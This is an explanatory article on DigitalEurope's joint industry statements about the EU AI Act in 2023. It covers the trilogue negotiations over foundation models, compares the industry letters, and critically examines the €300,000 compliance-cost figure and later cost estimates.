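# DigitalEurope and the joint industry statements on the EU AI Act in 2023

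## What is DigitalEurope, and what was being negotiated in 2023?

DigitalEurope is a trade association in Brussels that represents technology companies and national industry associations before EU institutions. In 2023 it lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, while the European Parliament, the Council (the ministers of the member states) and the European Commission were negotiating the final text. The hardest dispute was over foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. On 23 November 2023, about two weeks before the last round of talks, DigitalEurope and 32 national associations published a joint statement on the law. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December.

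### The association and its members

In October 2023 DigitalEurope said it had 105 corporations and 41 national trade associations as members, and claimed to represent more than 45,000 businesses through them. These figures come from its position paper of 16 October, *AI Act trilogues* (2023), which does not break down the 45,000. Most of those businesses must belong to a national association rather than to DigitalEurope directly. The national members included Bitkom and ZVEI in Germany, Numeum in France and Anitec-Assinform in Italy. Seven of the 41 came from outside the EU, among them techUK and IT Ukraine. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl was the Director General.

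The corporate members had different stakes in the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon developed foundation models or sold access to them. SAP makes business software, while Siemens, Bosch and Airbus make industrial equipment, car parts and aircraft. The law would affect such companies mainly because they build AI into other products. Philips, Siemens Healthineers and ResMed make medical devices, and DigitalEurope expected the vast majority of products in that field to fall under the law's strictest requirements short of a ban. OpenAI, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, all prominent in the 2023 debate, were not corporate members.

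A duty on the maker of a model can save work for the company that builds on it, so these members' interests did not fully align. DigitalEurope still took one position for all of them. Its October paper argued that whoever deploys a general-purpose system is best placed to meet the full requirements, and that the maker should help with documentation and information.

### How a trilogue works

An EU law normally begins as a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament and the Council each adopt their own amended version, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. They usually negotiate that text in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings between a few members of the Parliament, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency (Spain, in the second half of 2023) and the Commission. The Parliament Magazine describes the Commission as "a mediator of sorts". A deal then goes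 back to the Parliament and the Council for formal approval.

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), traces trilogues to three-way meetings in 1994. Kluger Dionigi and Koop point out in *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* that the treaties do not provide for trilogues, yet virtually every EU law now passes through them. The Parliament's rules govern how its negotiators conduct the talks and report back, but according to EPRS's *Understanding trilogue* (2025), no rule fixes the number of meetings or how they run in practice.

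Officials do much of the negotiating between the political meetings, mainly using a table with four columns: the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's version, the Council's version and the draft agreement. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November in which the Spanish presidency prepared the last round on the AI Act, has such a table attached. Green rows held wording ready for confirmation, red rows held points that only the politicians could settle, and an extra column gave the presidency's compromise proposals. Before offering these, the presidency had to ask the member states' ambassadors how far it could compromise, and the note contains six such questions.

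Outsiders see little of this while it happens. The presidency's note was marked LIMITE, which restricts its circulation. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU General Court had rejected any general presumption that the institutions may withhold four-column tables, but the tables remained hard to obtain. On 24 July 2023, during the AI Act talks, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Parliament's handling of a request for the table on another law, the Digital Markets Act. The decision is listed in EXTRAEUDEM's *Trilogues*, a collection hosted by the University of Pisa. Transparency International EU argued in *Trialogues what goes on behind closed doors* that without the tables and a public record of lobbying on each law, nobody can tell which parts of a law lobbyists influenced.

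Some lobbying papers become public through freedom of information requests. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, obtained several from the Swedish government this way and described them in *Byte by byte*. Meta had sent member states a 134-page table in the negotiators' own format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column. A joint public letter is much easier to find. It has a date and a list of signatories, and anyone can read it during the talks, but it shows only the part of the lobbying that the signatories chose to make public.

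### Rules for uses, and a technology without a fixed use

The Commission's April 2021 proposal based its requirements on what an AI system was for. It banned a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and kept most of its obligations for high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was a listed type of regulated product or a component of one, or if its provider intended it for a listed use in a field such as employment, education or law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes were subject to lighter transparency rules, and most other systems had no obligations.

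General-purpose AI, which has no fixed purpose, fitted this scheme badly. A model that can summarise a novel can also rank job applicants, but its developer need not intend either. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, a legal article from the time of the negotiations, argues that such a system would have escaped the high-risk rules altogether and that only the transparency duties would have applied to its output. Governments had noticed this well before ChatGPT. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed stating explicitly that systems without a high-risk purpose fell outside the high-risk rules. In May 2022 the French presidency took the opposite approach and drafted a chapter on general-purpose systems. That draft (Council of the European Union, 2022) defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends for broadly applicable functions such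 as speech recognition, question answering or translation.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a drafting problem became a public controversy over whether the law should regulate general-purpose AI itself or put duties only on those who apply it to high-risk uses. The argument for regulating the technology is that its developers know things about it that the companies adapting it do not. A hospital supplier that adapts another company's model cannot vouch for the data that went into it or document training it never saw. The argument against is that the AI Act was a law about applications, and that restricting a technology as such can slow every later use of it, including harmless ones. *Paving the path* found no assessment of this choice in the explanatory recitals that either the Council or the Parliament had added. DigitalEurope similarly complained that the Commission's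 impact assessment had not examined rules for general-purpose AI at all.

### The Council's position

The Council answered with Articles 4a to 4c of its negotiating position. The member states' ambassadors agreed the text on 18 November 2022 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), and ministers adopted it on 6 December. ChatGPT came out between those two dates, so the Council's rules were not a response to it.

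Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. These would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation that gives member states a say. The Commission would have to adopt that act within 18 months of the law entering into force. The provider would then check for itself that the system conformed, keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, and give the necessary information to companies that built high-risk systems on top of it.

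Article 4c exempted a provider from the duties on general-purpose AI if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of misuse, it had to act against it. The Council had accepted the principle of such duties but left most of their content to be decided later.

### The Parliament's Article 28b

The Parliament wrote a separate set of obligations into the law itself and applied them to foundation models instead of finished systems. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had at first gone further. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they proposed in March 2023 to classify as high-risk any system that could produce complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative German member, objected that this would cover many activities that carried no risk.

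Article 28b, in the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted in June, applied before a provider put a foundation model on the market. It made no difference whether the provider offered the model alone, inside a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence. The provider had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for instance with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
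- use only datasets under suitable governance, after examining their sources and possible biases;
- achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (openness to correction), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and verify this through extensive testing and evaluation with independent experts;
- apply standards for saving energy and resources, once these existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
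- write technical documentation and usable instructions, so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations;
- set up a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for compliance;
- register the model in an EU database.

The provider also had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Providers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

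These obligations applied regardless of a model's size, capability or intended use. A start-up's first model came under the same seven headings as GPT-4, although words such as "appropriate" left room for lighter requirements. DigitalEurope objected to this in October, calling most of the article's provisions potentially disproportionate because they applied whatever the level of risk.

### From the June vote to the December round

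The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL reported in *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The first trilogue took place the same day. The negotiators settled some of the less controversial parts in July and early October, but they could not yet agree on how to decide which systems were high-risk.

For foundation models they turned to a tiered approach, with heavier duties for the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the first public report of this plan to 17 October. DigitalEurope's paper, from the day before, discusses only the Council's and the Parliament's original positions. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft was already urging member states to regulate only the most capable category of models.

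The top tier would cover models with capabilities beyond the state of the art that "may not yet be fully understood". Their providers would need a strong strategy for reducing risks and would face regular checks by outside experts. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also lists red-teaming (testers trying to break a model's safeguards) before release and external audits afterwards. The Future Society, a policy research group, estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. At the fourth trilogue, on 24 October, negotiators explored possible compromises on foundation models but reached none.

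The talks broke down on 10 November. France, with support from Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. Verfassungsblog places the clash in a trilogue, but the presidency's note of 24 November lists no political trilogue between 24 October and 6 December. It mentions six technical meetings and many informal contacts, so the walkout presumably happened at a meeting below the political level. Euractiv, a news site that covers EU affairs, reported on 10 November that the whole law was at risk. European elections were due in June 2024, which left little time to start again.

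Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, the press reported on a non-paper, an informal position document, in which Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story published by Inquirer Technology. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents that explain how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The three governments would consider penalties only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper study of what had gone wrong, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

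They reasoned that risk lies in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, argued that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete at the top. The plan's codes were "mandatory", but a developer that ignored its code would initially have faced no penalty. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Verfassungsblog attributed the three governments' stance to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and campaigned against the Parliament's rules.

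DigitalEurope's joint statement appeared on 23 November, in the middle of this dispute. Five days later the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a compromise in another note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept two tiers and, unlike the non-paper, kept binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate the model, document it, inform companies that built on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

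The presidency proposed two numerical tests for the upper tier. A model would be presumed to belong there if its training had taken more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary computer calculations), or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Codes of practice, which the three governments preferred, remained but had a different role. A company could follow an approved code to show that it met its legal duties; otherwise it would have to prove compliance another way.

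Foundation models were one of twelve topics still open for the fifth trilogue, alongside the list of banned practices, exceptions for police, fines and the date the law would start to apply. The negotiators met from 6 to 8 December, and the wording was still changing when they began. A draft from 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), has square brackets around parts of the exemption for open-source models.

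## What did DigitalEurope and its co-signatories ask for?

In December 2022, a year before the last round of talks, DigitalEurope asked for almost nothing on foundation models. It later published a long position paper in which it reluctantly accepted that the law might give model developers some duties beyond transparency. By late November 2023, it wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency.

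### The first joint statement

DigitalEurope's *The AI Act* (2022) bears the date 5 December 2022, the day before ministers adopted the Council's position. Twenty-nine national associations co-signed it. They addressed the member states and made four requests for the coming trilogues:

- Governments should set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products or draft rules under a regulator's supervision.
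- Companies should be free to divide duties among themselves by contract.
- The law should not conflict with existing rules on machinery and medical devices.
- Each country should have one central contact point, so that national authorities apply the law consistently.

The signatories mentioned general-purpose AI once, as a recent development to take into account when dividing up duties. They credited three successive Council presidencies with increasing legal certainty, and did not ask the Council to exempt foundation models, although its text already contained articles on general-purpose AI that they could have objected to.

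DigitalEurope was still fairly relaxed in May 2023, when two Parliament committees approved a draft of Parliament's position. In its *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said that at first glance the text "strikes a good balance", though the association would keep working on the details.

### The position paper of October 2023

By 16 October DigitalEurope had criticised both institutions' texts. It now objected to the Council's Article 4b, arguing that the article could bring every general-purpose system under the strictest requirements, depending on what the Commission later decided. It wanted a "light-touch approach" that applied those requirements only to high-risk uses, as in the Commission's original proposal.

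DigitalEurope was more willing to negotiate over the Parliament's Article 28b. It called some level of risk management, data governance and cybersecurity "essential", but wanted any requirements to be "high-level, indicative" and in line with the state of the art. It also wanted a model's developer to be responsible only for risks that the developer controls. These would presumably include weak protection against theft of the model, but not a hospital's decision to trust the model's output. DigitalEurope reasoned that later developers and deployers shape many of the risks, since the same model can end up in a customer service chatbot or a medical diagnosis tool. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but making the requirements "indicative" would undermine much of it, because an authority can hardly penalise a company for missing an indicative requirement.

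DigitalEurope also wanted an exemption for open-source foundation models, which the Parliament had left out of its exemption for open-source components. DigitalEurope argued that few companies can afford to train such models, so European researchers and innovators need access to models trained by others, and that wider access would also let more people find security flaws and biases. Its proposal would have applied only minimal provisions to developers who released models under open-source "or similarly permissive licences". Because the exemption would have depended on the licence rather than the danger, a developer could have released a very capable model and escaped most duties. This is hard to reconcile with DigitalEurope's complaint that Article 28b ignored the level of risk.

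On copyright, it opposed the Parliament's plan to make developers disclose their use of protected training material. It considered such a duty out of place in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and pointed to Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive, which permits text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of material) unless the rightsholder opts out. But without disclosure, a newspaper that forbids the mining of its archive has no easy way to find out whether a developer obeyed.

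Most of the paper deals with other parts of the law. DigitalEurope proposed that a system in one of the listed fields should count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm and either made decisions itself or materially influenced them. The Parliament wanted to let providers decide that their system posed no significant risk, but require them to notify the authorities, who could object within three months. DigitalEurope feared hundreds of notifications a month and delays of up to a year. It preferred providers to keep their assessment on file and hand it over on request. Without notifications, an authority would have discovered a wrong assessment only if it had some other reason to ask for it.

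DigitalEurope asked for narrower bans on biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, citing systems that monitor a pilot's or driver's fatigue. It rejected the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Parliament wanted from deployers, arguing that providers' risk assessments and existing data protection assessments already covered the same issues. That position is hard to reconcile with its argument that deployers of general-purpose AI are best placed to meet the full requirements.

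#### Existing product-safety bodies

DigitalEurope wanted companies that make regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, to keep working with the inspectors they already knew. Many of these products need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale. DigitalEurope read the draft as requiring these bodies to obtain a new designation under the AI Act. It asked for automatic recognition of these bodies and of the authorities that monitor products on the market.

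It raised the same issue that autumn at a joint event with three other associations, MedTech Europe, COCIR (medical imaging and health IT) and CECIMO (machine tools). Four members of the Parliament from four political groups co-hosted the event. According to MedTech Europe's event report (2023), Geofrey De Visscher of the certification company SGS said that assessing an AI medical device takes about 18 months on average, and can take from nine months to several years. Andreas Purde of TÜV SÜD, another certifier, said that notified bodies were already assessing such devices, and that a clash between the AI Act and the medical device rules could keep some of the devices off the EU market.

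Both men worked for companies that a redesignation would have affected, but the shortage of capacity was real. The EU had already had to extend the transition to its new medical device rules. Automatic recognition would have avoided another backlog, but it would also have let a body assess AI without first showing it had the expertise.

#### The 48 months

In the paper's last paragraph, DigitalEurope asked for a transition of "at least 48 months" before the law applied. The Council's text allowed 36 months, according to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Policy and Regulation*. If the law had entered into force in 2024, companies would have had until at least 2028.

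DigitalEurope argued that authorities, testing bodies, companies and the organisations writing harmonised standards all needed time to prepare. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with a law, and DigitalEurope wanted them ready well before the requirements took effect. It also cited the medical device rules, where problems with product assessments had forced the Commission to propose a delay of at least three and a half years.

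The precedent shows that the EU can set a deadline its own testing system cannot meet, but not that 48 months was the right figure, for which DigitalEurope offered no calculation. DigitalEurope also did not propose an earlier date for parts of the law that needed no technical standards, such as the bans. It wanted to restrict, "if not exclude", the Commission's power to write common specifications, which could substitute for missing standards. Without that fallback, any delay in the standards would have strengthened the case for postponing the law again.

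### The joint statement of 23 November

DigitalEurope published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) a little over five weeks later, with little more than a page of text before the signatures. The signatories identified foundation models and the overlap with sectoral laws as two sticking points. They cited low AI use among European companies, the EU's small share of AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) and a compliance cost of over €300,000 for a small firm.

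They supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules on foundation models to "transparency standards". They did not name the governments, but the Reuters report *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (Foo, 2023) identified the proposal as that of France, Germany and Italy. The signatories did not mention that proposal's codes of conduct. They also left open whether the transparency standards should be binding, so either a legal duty to publish documentation or a voluntary model card would have been compatible with their request.

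Either way, this was a harder line than in October, when DigitalEurope had accepted weak versions of requirements on risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. Under transparency rules alone, a developer would have had to describe its model but not secure it or reduce its risks.

The signatories also criticized the tiered approach. They wrote that the concept of "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof", but gave no argument for either claim. The tiers partly addressed DigitalEurope's earlier complaint that Article 28b treated all models alike, since smaller developers would have avoided the heaviest duties. DigitalEurope could have replied that a capable model is not necessarily risky, but the letter does not include that argument.

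The three governments' proposal probably made it easier for DigitalEurope to take the harder line, because it could now support an option that already had powerful backers. DigitalEurope had also been in contact with Mistral. At the autumn event, Bonefeld-Dahl led a conversation with the start-up's adviser Cédric O. According to MedTech Europe's summary, O thought that regulating generative AI too much and too soon would harm European companies. The conversation does not show that O influenced the letter.

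The remaining requests were closer to DigitalEurope's earlier positions:

- **Risk-based approach.** The law should focus on high-risk uses and should not treat all software without an intended purpose as high-risk. This objection fitted the Council's 2022 text better than the tiered plan.
- **Sectoral laws.** Negotiators should remove conflicts with product-safety legislation, especially in healthcare. The signatories did not repeat the request for automatic recognition of notified bodies.
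- **Division of duties.** The law should promote information sharing and let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves. A start-up that buys access to a large developer's model would often have had to accept whatever terms the developer offered.
- **Copyright.** Existing law already had provisions that could help, namely the permission for text and data mining and the opt-out.

The signatories said that "a broad alliance of industry and civil society" supported the risk-based approach, but no civil society group signed the letter. People who wanted stricter rules used similar language. For example, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, said at the autumn event that the Parliament was "building on the Commission's high-risk approach".

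At least one manufacturer, Siemens Healthineers, supported the complaint about healthcare. Its spokesperson, Georgina Prodhan, told Reuters that negotiators seemed to have stopped caring about the content and just wanted to finish. "We are simply collateral damage," she said. On DigitalEurope's website, the sentence making the copyright request breaks off just before the word "opt-out". Reuters quoted it that way, so its readers learned about the permission to mine but not about the right to refuse.

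The November letter contains no timetable. The 48-month demand was DigitalEurope's own, and the 32 associations did not endorse it by signing the letter. They also did not accuse the negotiators of rushing. Bonefeld-Dahl came closest to that in May, when she asked for time to try out the rules on companies "before we rush to impose compliance obligations". Fourteen other associations had complained about the pace of the lawmaking itself in BIA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, which urged the Parliament to "take the necessary time" while it was still preparing its position. DigitalEurope did not sign that statement, although three of its members did.

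### Who signed in November

All 32 co-signatories were among the 41 national members that DigitalEurope had listed in October. No individual company or outside association signed. The list therefore shows agreement within one organisation, which is weaker evidence than the same demand from 32 unconnected groups. By contrast, DigitalEurope's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) also carries the names of outside bodies such as CECIMO, COCIR and the Federation of German Industries.

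The national signatures still had some political value. Twenty-nine of the associations came from 22 EU countries, and each could take the letter to its own government. They included Bitkom and ZVEI from Germany, Numeum and AFNUM from France, and Anitec-Assinform from Italy, the three countries whose governments opposed binding rules. Twenty-four of the associations that signed the letter had also signed the 2022 statement, but Bitkom had not.

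Nine members did not sign in November. Four were from outside the EU: techUK, Switzerland's SWICO, Norway's Abelia and Moldova's ATIC. The others were Agoria in Belgium, the Croatian Chamber of Economy, Dansk Erhverv in Denmark, KIGEiT in Poland and SECIMAVI in France. Five of the nine had signed in 2022. Their missing signatures are weak evidence that some of them disliked the harder line on foundation models, since an association can also miss a deadline or leave the matter to another body in its country.

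### Two letters that DigitalEurope did not sign

Other industry groups were making similar demands. CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, led 15 associations in a letter of 29 September. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* reported it ahead of the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) contains the full text. The 15 included BVDW, a German association for digital business, and four members of DigitalEurope: AFNUM, Anitec-Assinform, Digital Poland and Lithuania's Infobalt. All four later signed DigitalEurope's November statement.

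Six associations published another letter on 27 November, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). BSA, which represents software companies, had signed the September letter, as had CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, eco and ITI. The Developers Alliance was the only new signatory.

| | 29 September: 15 associations | 16 October: DigitalEurope alone | 23 November: DigitalEurope and 32 members | 27 November: six associations |
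|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Rules only for high-risk applications | Light rules; duties only for risks the developer controls | Transparency only | Information sharing with deployers; rules developed jointly with industry and experts |
| Tiers by capability | No mention | No mention | Impossible to measure | Criteria lack a clear link to risk |
| Copyright | No duplication of existing law | No new duty | Existing law can help | No new duty |
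| Open source | Support and preserve it | Exempt open models from most duties | No mention | No mention |
| Product-safety laws | No mention | Keep existing inspectors and authorities | Remove conflicts, especially in healthcare | No mention |
| Transition period | No mention | At least 48 months | No mention | No mention |

The September coalition went further than DigitalEurope in November. If the law had covered models only in high-risk applications, a developer would have had no transparency duty for the model itself. Unlike DigitalEurope, the coalition also asked that developers be able to limit their liability for what third parties did with their systems.

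Its list of overlapping laws included the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and the rules on political advertising, which all matter to online platforms, but no product safety law. DigitalEurope's members included machine builders and medical device companies, which probably explains why it gave so much attention to notified bodies and the medical device rules.

On the tiers, the six associations argued that a model's capability does not determine the risk of the systems people build with it, a point missing from DigitalEurope's statement four days earlier. They also wrote that any technical test for "high impact" should follow the scientific consensus, after consultation with industry, academics and civil society. A negotiator could have accepted that condition and kept the tiers, but accepting DigitalEurope's claim that nobody could measure the difference between them would have meant dropping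 them.

The two groups used almost the same words on copyright. The six associations described the EU's "existing comprehensive copyright protection and enforcement framework", cited the same article of the Copyright Directive and called the new duty "out of place in the AI Act". All of this had appeared in DigitalEurope's October paper. Either the groups had shared a draft or the six had borrowed from DigitalEurope, so the two letters are not independent evidence of the industry's view on copyright.

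## Do the statements' figures and arguments hold up?

The November statement's best-known figure is a compliance cost of "well over €300,000" for a company with 50 employees that puts one AI product on the market. DigitalEurope and its co-signatories called this "the Commission's own data" and cited page 153 of a 2021 study. That page does contain a calculation, but the signatories left out most of its conditions.

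### The €300,000 estimate

The source is Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced it for the Commission. According to its legal notice, the study reflects only the authors' views, and the Commission does not guarantee the accuracy of the data.

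The calculation concerns a 50-person firm that has no quality management system. The firm has to set one up, pay an outside body to audit it and get one product approved. Renda and colleagues put the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000. For a firm of the same size that already has such a system, they give €159,000 to €202,000. Their lists of fixed and variable costs produce this breakdown:

| First-year cost, 50 employees | No quality management system | System already in place |
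|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system, training, paperwork | €63,300–123,300 | €7,000 |
| Outside audit of the system | €24,400–48,800 | €24,400–48,800 |
| Information security system and its audit | €46,900 | €46,900 |
| Product documentation and its review | €9,800–28,100 | €9,800–28,100 |
| Running costs for one year | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Total | €215,800–318,500 | €159,400–202,200 |

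"Well over €300,000" somewhat overstates even the top of the range for a firm without a system. The phrase "one single AI-enabled product" also suggests that the firm would pay this sum again for each product, but at most €28,100 of it is specific to the product. The rest pays for company-wide systems and a year of running them.

The estimate for firms that already have a system may be too high. Renda and colleagues write that such firms would pay for oversight of the system anyway, but they include €62,400 for it. Without that item, the range would be about €97,000 to €140,000.

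Most of the numbers come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips (a DigitalEurope member). He estimated what it costs a company with 100 employees to get a medical device approved, and six of the eleven people who gave feedback at a workshop considered his estimates the most realistic. The researchers then scaled them down, assuming that half of the set-up and audit costs stay the same regardless of the firm's size. The cost of approving a medical device may be a poor guide to the cost of approving recruitment software.

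The most important missing condition is that the calculation applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes in *AI Act* that the Commission also tested the law's effect on small and medium-sized firms and concluded that most would not be affected. Some industry estimates were higher, such as a survey of 113 AI companies in which 33% expected to be covered.

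The figure is too low in one respect. It covers the quality management system and the approval, but not the work of meeting the law's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy, which Renda and colleagues estimate separately. It also leaves out sales lost while a firm waits for approval. A firm with a high-risk product and no quality management system could have paid more than the signatories claimed.

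### The 2021 dispute over the same study

CEPS had already objected to another group's use of these numbers. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller also put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000, enough to reduce its profits by 40%, according to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021).

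In September 2021, CEPS argued in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that Mueller had applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that firms already met some of the requirements. With these corrections, the study's yearly estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of Mueller's total.

CEPS estimated that a quality management system would cost an individual firm €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, for a first-year total of €264,400 to about €401,400. Only providers of high-risk AI systems needed a quality management system, and only those without one would pay the full amount.

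CEPS also objected to Mueller's €400,000, but this objection was weaker because the study contains the same total for a company with 100 employees. Mueller wrongly applied it to a small business, which Tech Monitor defines as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Two years later, DigitalEurope chose the right size of firm but dropped the conditions, which Mueller had kept, that the product was high-risk and needed a quality management system.

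The Commission had left the cost of such systems out of its impact assessment. Its staff said that most companies making AI already had them and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That assumption is more plausible for a large company such as Siemens than for a new start-up. Still, the signatories described the estimate as the Commission's own data, although the Commission had declined to use it.

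The estimate also concerns finished high-risk products, not foundation models. The researchers completed it in April 2021, before the institutions began drafting rules for general-purpose AI. The signatories nevertheless cited the €300,000 immediately before supporting a limit of transparency requirements for foundation models. A 50-person firm with a high-risk product would have needed its quality management system whatever the negotiators decided about those models. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* repeated the number as Commission data, without the conditions.

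### How €319,000 became €600,000

DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a March 2026 letter about the law that amended the AI Act, used the estimate again. This time the signatories wrote "up to €319,000" and specified a high-risk system, which corrected two of the earlier faults. They still did not mention that the figure is for a firm with no quality management system. They called the sum "initial", although it includes a year of running costs, and added up to €150,000 for each later year, compared with €71,400 in the study.

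They also cited "further studies" that put the initial cost at €600,000. The letter's footnote names only one, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel's *European AI Standards* (2025), which the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute published. Its authors interviewed 23 organisations, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about the technical standards for high-risk AI. They report these expected costs:

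- about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of management's time;
- more than €200,000 for certification at a medical technology company;
- €200,000 to €300,000 a year at legal technology companies.

From this, Kilian and colleagues conclude that compliance costs €100,000 to €300,000 a year. The figure €600,000 appears in neither their cost findings nor their recommendations. It is the sum of three amounts listed in a note to Bonefeld-Dahl's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), an opinion article published the day after the letter: €300,000 for annual operation, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

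Those amounts come from different companies, and no company in the study reported paying all three. The legal technology companies' annual costs probably already include staff, so the sum probably counts salaries twice. Two of the three items also recur every year, so they are not initial costs. The interviewees were forecasting costs before the standards were finished. Even Kilian and colleagues thought that such costs "might seem reasonable" for providers of high-risk systems. They worried more about companies that would follow the rules voluntarily to reassure customers.

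Mueller's numbers reappeared in 2026 too. The joint letter put small and medium-sized firms' loss of profit at 30% to 40%, and Bonefeld-Dahl's article has €31 billion in the headline and a possible 20% fall in AI investment in the text. Mueller had linked the 40% loss to a cost of €400,000, so a cost of €600,000 should have produced a larger loss unless the firm was also more profitable. Bonefeld-Dahl's own estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act was €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, costs would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion.

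### What Article 28b would have cost model developers

The November signatories warned against regulating new European developers "out of existence", but did not estimate what the rules on foundation models would cost them. The following month, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) provided an estimate. The group used the Parliament's Article 28b because it was the strictest version under negotiation. It compared the cost of compliance with the investment needed to build a model, counting chips, other hardware, electricity and a year of salaries. For models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, compliance cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment, with the highest share for the smallest model.

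The smallest model would have required these extra costs:

- €362,500 for internal testing by five additional employees over three months, on San Francisco salaries;
- €101,162 for external testing by experts charging $3,000 a day, including the developer's own staff time and a 10% chance of having to repeat the test;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The cost comes to about €824,000 on an investment of about €61 million. For the largest model, it would have been about €1.4 million on almost €2 billion. A quality management system accounts for €330,000 of the €360,000, and that €330,000 figure comes from the same 2021 research that DigitalEurope used. A cost of this size could cripple a 50-person company, but it would hardly matter to a company that spends €61 million on a model.

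The estimate depends heavily on salaries. The Future Society took about €41 million, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, and applied it to every model. That is two thirds of the investment in the smallest model. A developer with a tenth of that payroll would have invested about €23 million, and compliance would have cost 3.5% of that. The Future Society also assumed that developers buy their chips instead of renting them, which makes the percentage smaller. The calculation leaves out some of Article 28b's duties, such as checking datasets and summarising copyrighted training material.

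The Future Society called the estimate preliminary, and it wanted stricter binding rules than those then under discussion. But its numbers would have to be wrong by a very large factor before compliance threatened a company such as OpenAI or Google. That conclusion does not extend to smaller developers, because the analysis does not cover models below 10^24 operations, although Article 28b did, and fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller budget.

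### AI use and unicorns

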